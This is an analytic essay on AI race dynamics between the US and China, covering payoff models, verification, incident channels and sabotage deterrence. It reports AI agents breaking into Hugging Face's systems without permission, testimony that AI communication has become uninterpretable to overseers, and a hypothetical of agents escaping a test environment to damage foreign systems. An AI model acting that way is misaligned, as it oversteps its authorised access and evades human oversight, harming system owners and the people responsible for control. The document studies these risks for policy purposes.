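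The break-in did not change Trump's position. On 14 September he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, and that he wanted to keep America ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". He did not say that America was more careful than China. Since he thought the danger was exaggerated, he didn't need the responsible-leader argument, and the accident gave him no new reason to race.

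Elliot Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model are hard to combine with a model that anyone may download and alter. He argues that China is already ahead in open models, with its Qwen model downloaded three billion times in six months. His argument is about influence, so it would be the same even if Chinese developers were as careful as anyone.

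In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also questions the comparison between METR's evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because banks listen to their supervisors only when the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do.

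Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, energy or trained people to turn it into military power. He also thinks that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to act before the lead became permanent.

Bauschard is less convincing when he says that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI might escape human control, yet assuming it will be an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems or, if they kept control, could use them for conquest. Both are reasons to worry about China, but only the first involves an accident.

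In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for an American law, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also described Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a company with good safety practices leads others to copy them. He wrote that this did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". This comes close to rejecting the responsible-leader argument for companies, but he kept it for countries, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

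The distinction is harder to keep in practice, because Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is therefore running both races at once and drawing its competitors into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the improvement in safety is worth the extra speed. On China he mostly agrees with Amodei. He thinks America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

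### The Senate hearing

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, with the Hugging Face break-in as its main example. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and asked for independent tests throughout a model's development.

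Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, mostly wanted developers to pay for damage, saying "If you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor, suggested strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even without proof that it had been careless. The day before, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California to stop its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

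Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe compensation whether the accident came from the company's recklessness or the technology's hazards, and every developer would have a financial reason to prevent a similar accident. But strict liability depends on courts that can make the company pay. An American court would have much more trouble collecting from a Chinese company, so senators who discussed liability after OpenAI's accident might respond quite differently to a Chinese one.

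When the discussion turned to stricter safeguards, senators from both parties raised China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", she said. Both senators were making the argument in premise 3, which doesn't depend on China being especially careless.

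Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the premise, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so closely. He has a point about motive, since the Chinese government has at least as much reason as the American one to fear software that disobeys.

But Beijing may not be able to control its AI agents, even if it wants to. Gallego next asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", meaning it had already happened, and said researchers had no reliable technical solution. Beijing's fear of losing control makes an agreement more plausible, but it could face the same technical problem, so that fear doesn't make a Chinese accident unlikely.

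### Beijing's answer

A Chinese official could have used the break-in to argue that the Americans were reckless and that China must therefore lead. An American company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, whose investigators had turned to a Chinese model after American ones refused to help.

Beijing's responses on 14 September were mostly about Amodei's essay, especially its request for tighter chip controls. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry described Amodei's warning about China as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook" behind the safety language.

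Global Times also published comments from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, of a research institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. His argument resembles securitization theory applied to a private company.

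The Chinese critics had some grounds for their reading of Amodei's essay, since it contained strategic moves as well as precautions and he openly hoped to preserve the American lead. Their reaction supports the earlier worry that chip controls could increase hostility, even though the controls do not require America to hurry.

Global Times did make one argument about safety, in an editorial that said excluding China from AI innovation would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It used the danger of an accident as a reason to include China, whereas an American making the accident argument would use it as a reason to win the race. The claim suits Beijing, which wants the chips, but it could still be true. Sharing safety research with China might make accidents rarer, although giving it access to chips might also make the race closer.

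None of these statements, as reported, includes the claim that American recklessness obliges China to win. But they are weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believe. China's government is about to send its leader to Washington and hopes for fewer restrictions on its companies, so it has good reason to talk about cooperation in public, whatever its planners say in private.

### The summit and the warning channel

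Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after that exchange. He said AI must always remain "under human control", while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

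This was a modest result. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

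Trade may have done more than the break-in to bring about the AI channel between China and the US. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade talks. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) lists other results of the summit, including a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and two pandas for an American zoo. Officials who were already bargaining over tariffs could easily add AI to the agenda. The break-in probably made a channel for AI incidents a more obvious request, but the meetings would have happened anyway.

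Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in a speech at a dinner on 10 November that he would travel with Trump to Shenzhen, where Trump and China's president were due to meet during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the relationship to focus mainly on cooperation, according to *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Phoenix television network (凤凰网).

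Bessent had said in September that the Chinese would not pause. He could believe that and still want the channel, because a warning line does not require either side to slow down. It is also much easier to arrange than the agreement that premise 6 rules out, because a government that is not told about the other's accident misses a warning but does not lose the race. The channel therefore shows that the two governments can agree on something useful about AI, but it is little evidence of whether either would accept limits on its own progress.

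On 17 November, the eve of the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The officials who played RAND's game about rogue AI had wanted a private line to Beijing, set up jointly before any crisis. The announced channel would not meet that need if nobody staffed it.

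### How good a test was it?

The July break-in only indirectly tests the accident argument between countries. The accident was American, so no American could cite it as proof that China was reckless, but it can show how Americans explain an accident of their own. They mostly blamed the technology, commercial pressure or gaps in the law, as one would expect if people excuse their own side. But similar incidents at other companies do point to the technology, so unbiased Americans might have said much the same.

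The break-in is a better test of the argument as it applies between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, could have used the accident to justify its own effort to win, but it called for a general slowdown. The test is still imperfect, because Anthropic had its own incidents to explain and the same government could regulate both companies. Anthropic may also have kept racing while declining to make the argument in public, since it was reported in November to be developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

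The governments' cooperation in September was also easier because the break-in did little harm. Thirty thousand deaths would bring grief, anger and demands for punishment that a break-in at a software platform did not. Neither government had to explain deaths to its public or decide within hours whether an attack was under way.

The views of Amodei and Senators Peters and Ernst hint at how Washington might treat a Chinese disaster. Amodei already expected Chinese developers to run risks that American ones avoid, and the senators already expected China to keep going. Each of them could easily take the South Asian blackout as confirmation. But Amodei also wanted to coordinate with Beijing, and both senators wanted stronger safeguards at home, so it is hard to say what any of them would do.

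The incident channel could eventually provide a fairer test. Suppose Beijing used the channel to report that a Chinese company's agents had broken out of a test environment and damaged systems abroad. American officials could treat the report as a warning about their own agents, or as proof that China was reckless. If they chose the second, Beijing might not send another report, because honest reports would give its rival an argument for racing.

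## When does the argument justify racing, and when does it favour an agreement?

After the blackout, the president could tell American companies to race, order them to slow down whatever China does, or offer Beijing an agreement under which both sides slow down. The accident argument's reason against slowing down unilaterally is premise 3, that someone will build advanced AI whatever we do. Its reason against an agreement is premise 6, that no enforceable one is available. If either premise is false, the rival's recklessness may be a reason to do something other than race.

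### Three policies compared

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the two premises. A safe win for our side is worth 1, a safe win for the rival is worth 0.5, and a disaster is worth 0. We have a 70% chance of arriving first if we race and a 40% chance if we slow down alone. Each side's accident risk from the earlier example is now the chance of disaster if that side arrives first. The blackout raises our risk from 10.4% to 18.2% and the rival's from 18.2% to 28.4%. Racing adds 10 percentage points to our risk.

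If both sides keep an agreement, a safe outcome is worth 0.75, halfway between winning and losing, and the risk of disaster is half our unhurried risk. If the rival breaks the agreement, the result is the same as if we had slowed down alone.

Before the blackout, racing is worth 0.680. We win 70% of the time with a system that is safe 79.6% of the time, which contributes 0.557. The rival wins 30% of the time with a system that is safe 81.8% of the time, and because its win counts for half, that contributes 0.123. The other values follow in the same way:

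| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| Slow down alone | 0.604 | 0.542 |
| Agreement that both sides keep | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| Trust needed to prefer an agreement | 71% | 49% |

The blackout makes every policy worse, racing by 0.070 and a kept agreement by only 0.029. Racing is always better than slowing alone and worse than a kept agreement, so the choice depends on how likely the rival is to keep its word. Before the blackout, we should prefer an agreement only if that chance is above 71%. After the blackout, the threshold falls to 49%.

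But the blackout also lowers our trust that the rival would keep an agreement. Suppose a careful rival would keep one 90% of the time and a reckless rival 40% of the time. The blackout raises the probability that this rival is reckless from 50% to 71%, so our trust falls from 65% to 54%. Racing was better before the blackout because an agreement required more than 65% trust. It now requires less than 54%, so an agreement is better even though we trust the rival less.

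If a reckless rival would comply only 20% of the time, trust falls from 55% to 40%, and racing is better both before and after the disaster. An agreement becomes the better choice once the reckless rival's compliance rate rises above about 32%. The choice in this example therefore depends on verification, meaning ways of checking that the other side keeps an agreement. The second official in Washington is right only if a reckless government would cheat more than two times in three even under inspections.

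With these risks, whatever the compliance rates, racing can still be the better choice after the accident if it was before, but the accident never makes racing better where an agreement was better before. The margins are thin, though. At 54% trust, offering an agreement is worth 0.618 and racing 0.610, and nobody could measure the real inputs precisely enough to rely on that difference.

### Other assumptions

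Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| What changes | Trust needed before | Trust needed after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 49% |
| Racing adds 20 points to our risk | 6% | None |
| Racing gives us only a 60% chance of winning | 35% | 23% |
| We catch cheating early and still have a 50% chance of winning | 47% | 24% |
| We catch cheating late and have a 20% chance of winning | 85% | 69% |
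| The rival's hazard does not apply to our system | 71% | 66% |
| A safe rival win is worth 0.8, a kept agreement 0.9 | 2% | 2% |
| A safe rival win is worth 0.2, a kept agreement 0.6 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Inspectors can help even if they don't make the rival more honest. If they catch cheating early, we lose less when the rival cheats, so after the accident an agreement is worth making if the rival is at least 24% likely to keep it. That includes the rival that would cheat four times in five if reckless, which we think is 40% likely to keep an agreement.

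In the row about unrelated hazards, the accident argument can work as the second official intends. If careful rivals comply 95% of the time and reckless ones 50%, the accident lowers our trust that the rival will comply from 72.5%, which was enough to justify an agreement, to 63%, which now favours racing. This can happen only if we learn a good deal about the rival from the accident and almost nothing about our own machines.

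In the last row, an official fears the rival's rule so much that she would race even if the rival were certain to keep an agreement. After the accident, she still prefers racing to a kept agreement, but only very slightly.

The example has so far assumed premise 3, because somebody always builds the system. Many formal models do the same. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats it as certain that exactly one of two countries will build AGI. But if the rival might stop when it saw us stop, and a world where nobody builds the system is worth 0.75, slowing alone would beat racing if the chance of the rival stopping was above 52% before the accident, or 33% after it. Premise 3 therefore only has to be fairly doubtful, not false, for the case for racing to fail.

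### What the investigators find

The cause of the accident matters more than the accident itself. The next table uses the earlier figures for an inquiry's possible findings to show how much trust we need and how much we have left.

| | Trust needed | Trust left if reckless rivals comply 40% of the time | Trust left if they comply 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's accident, cause unknown | 49% | 54% | 40% |
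| Rival skipped a standard test | 66% | 42% | 22% |
| Rival skipped no test | 36% | 65% | 55% |
| The accident was our own | 32% | 65% | 55% |

Under either assumption about compliance, the case for racing is stronger if the inquiry finds that a test was skipped, and the case for an agreement is stronger if it finds a clean record. A president who chose a policy before the inquiry reported would be doing so without the most important fact.

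The last row also describes how an official in Beijing might see the blackout if she thinks her own side is careful. She has learned that careful developers can black out a city, but nothing new about the Americans, so she needs only 32% trust to prefer an agreement. The government responsible for an accident may therefore be easier to persuade to negotiate than the government that watched it happen. But she would first have to admit that the technology was at fault, and it would be simpler to blame and punish the company.

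### When both sides see the danger

An agreement is much easier to keep if neither side wants to cheat. Abraham and colleagues give a rule for when this is the case. Suppose the first country to finish gets *A* and the other gets *B*, and a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of finishing first. A country that accelerates alone then gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the shared harm from the added danger is smaller than this gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, mutual caution is stable, because neither country benefits from breaking it.

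With *A* at 1, *B* at 0.5 and *x* at 30%, the dividing line is 0.1. An accident that raised both governments' estimate of the cost from 0.08 to 0.12 would therefore remove their reason to cheat. But Abraham and colleagues stress that both governments must share the assessment. If Washington concludes that AI is dangerous while Beijing concludes that one company was careless, only Washington loses its reason to cheat.

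*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 10% for a government that thinks disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% for one that thinks it is 99 times as bad. For a government with a *k* of 6, it is about 14%. The blackout raises our own risk from 10.4% to 18.2%, which puts that government above its threshold.

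Fear of losing affects how much trust a government needs before it holds back, but not where this line falls. Someone who dreads Chinese rule can therefore accept that the race is an assurance game and still want to race. One reader of the post objected that a leader who hopes advanced AI will save him from ageing may value a quick win almost as much as he fears disaster, and his *k* would then be close to 1.

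*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety work to catch up. In between, either pattern can persist, so firms facing identical risks could race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. An accident in that middle range may affect the firms' behaviour more by changing these expectations than by changing the risk.

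### Conditions that push each way

Outside the models, six conditions seem to matter most:

| Condition | Favours racing | Favours an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose accident | The rival's | Our own, or one on each side |
| Cause | A precaution that the rival skipped | A fault that ordinary tests would miss |
| Size of lead | We are so far ahead that the rival cannot catch up | The two sides are close and both could lose |
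| Time left | Months | Years |
| Domestic interests | Powerful groups gain from blaming the rival | Powerful groups would pay for the next accident |
| Preparation | No channel or inspection plan exists | Officials already have both |

Sources disagree about how a lead affects the case for racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib compare the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. They argue that a runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the rival is ten miles away, but that two runners who both start at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They add that if each step ahead is worth more than the last, as when AI speeds up its own development, extra effort gains least when the competitors are level.

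Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find instead that a race is most likely when two states are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. In their model, each state can either pause safely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that two equal states both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

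The same formulas give different results if one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. The leader pauses without any agreement once a catastrophe is 1.35 times as bad as a win is good, but the follower keeps racing until it is about 3.6 times as bad. A lead thus makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The two papers are therefore compatible. Near parity, both sides gain most from a truce, but each also has the most to fear from the other's cheating.

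An agreement is more likely to hold if advanced AI is still far off. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, a country that cheats can expect its rival to race from then on. That threat deters cheating only if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because otherwise the cheater may win before the punishment starts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring will calm the early stages of a race, when the leader can see that its rival is years behind. Near the end, monitoring can do harm, because a laggard that can see it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A blackout that happened five years before the finish would therefore be a much better basis for an agreement than one that happened five months before it.

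The models also simplify by treating each government as a single actor. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration plays a second game at home, over who wins the next election, and that its short-term moves there may conflict with the country's long-term interest. An agreement would also have to survive the next administration, so Beijing has its own reason to ask how often American governments keep their commitments.

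### What a successful warning shot requires

Any agreement after an accident would depend on people drawing the right lesson quickly. An analysis on an online forum, whose writers want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, lists the conditions for that. The accident must be likely to happen, and must happen early enough for people to act on it. It must be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further development, rather than want more AI for protection. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

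The blackout meets several of these criteria. It was sudden, it killed thirty thousand people and investigators traced it to an AI system. It is less clear that it would feel vivid in Washington. According to the forum analysis, a 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression abroad outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. The blackout is far worse than either, but Americans would experience it from a distance, much as they did the Ukrainian one.

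The requirement about backlash is the most doubtful. The forum writers expect that if a foreign adversary used AI to attack infrastructure, the public would be angry at the adversary rather than at AI. The accident argument depends on the same reaction, but an accident would give people less reason than an attack to hate the country responsible.

Of these requirements, governments can do the most about having a policy ready. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a cautionary example. Experts could not rule out that it began with a laboratory leak, and few researchers worldwide were deliberately making viruses more dangerous, so a ban would have disrupted little work. Yet as of August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered around the world, and the issue may have become harder to settle because it had turned partisan. The forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*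 argues more generally that people see a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean.

Another post, *Warning shots*, disputes that people must die before governments will act. It argues that politicians could usually wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake, whereas uncontrolled AI threatens them too. Its closest comparison is nuclear weapons, whose danger governments recognised before any had exploded. That suggests governments can reach the shared assessment an agreement depends on without an accident, but the failure to control nuclear weapons shows that the assessment alone isn't enough.

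### What inspectors would check

Premise 6 is partly a claim about engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states won't limit themselves if they can't tell whether others are doing the same, and sets out six layers of checks that could reinforce one another. It works through problems such as finding hidden flaws in large numbers of chips, accounting for how a data centre used its computing power, and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments.

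Deciding what the rules should forbid is harder. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a developer had shown its system to be safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that researchers understand AI safety too poorly for that, so it considers limits on the computing power used in training. Such a limit is easier to check, but it would not have prevented the blackout if the grid software was a small model that had been given too much control.

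### Options between racing and a treaty

The president doesn't have to settle the question of trust at once, because several smaller measures need less of it.

Sharing safety methods is the easiest to justify. If American help cut the rival's risk after the blackout from 28.4% to 20%, racing would be worth 0.623 instead of 0.610, and slowing alone 0.567 instead of 0.542. Even an official determined to race should want the rival's system to be safe, in case it is built first. The main objection is that safer technology doesn't end the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but that racing can remain self-sustaining even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology can.

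Incident reporting would build on the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. It matters most for systems that a company uses internally but hasn't released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint.

Even an honest report of an AI incident may not identify the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after a plane crash, investigators can usually establish what failed, and airlines can fix it. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. The other side would then learn from the report that something happened, but not whether the company or the technology was to blame.

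Export controls can work without the rival's consent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that cooperation may be unnecessary if chip controls and very strong security for model weights preserve the American lead. In the example, if controls raised our chance of winning from 40% to 55% when we don't hurry, taking our time after the accident would be worth 0.611, about the same as racing without controls. But controls help safety only if the government uses the advantage to take more care. The more serious objection is that the rival might start a war. Goldstein and Salib warn that a country that expects its opponent to leap ahead may prefer a war now to a war later. They would rather have a laboratory that both governments own and run, kept at the frontier so that both get the most powerful systems at the same time.

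Sharing the gains would directly weaken the motive for racing. If a safe rival win is worth 0.8 to us instead of 0.5, and a kept agreement is worth 0.9, we need only 2% trust that an agreement will be kept to prefer one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests a "windfall clause", a binding promise that the winner will pass part of its profits to the loser. But a winning country with overwhelming power could break the promise, and a rival that expects this will race anyway.

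The most forceful option is deterrence by threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threats would escalate in steps that both sides understand, from spying on developers to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, and finally large attacks on data centres. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, because each would enforce the limit on the other. This would make up for the lack of an enforcer described in premise 6.

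Critics mainly doubt that either side would know when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt, objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether the threats would be credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal admits. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for the other government to watch and sabotage the project.

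Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make those threats stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could complement cooperation by giving the two sides time to solve the technical problems together.

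Accidents are especially dangerous under such a system because they can be mistaken for sabotage. Covert sabotage makes an AI system fail for no obvious reason, which is also what happened to the South Asian grid. If Washington had spent years threatening to make Chinese AI malfunction in order to prevent a race, Beijing might well conclude that Washington had caused the blackout. An inquiry could correct the mistake, but it would have to rely on records that neither side wanted the other to see.

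Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could avoid disaster however the technology develops. Manual controls on the grid, for example, would have shortened the blackout whatever its cause. Preparing this way involves neither winning the race nor slowing it. It would do little against a system powerful enough to overcome the defences, but a government that can survive a rival's accident has less reason to panic after one and more time to find out what caused it.
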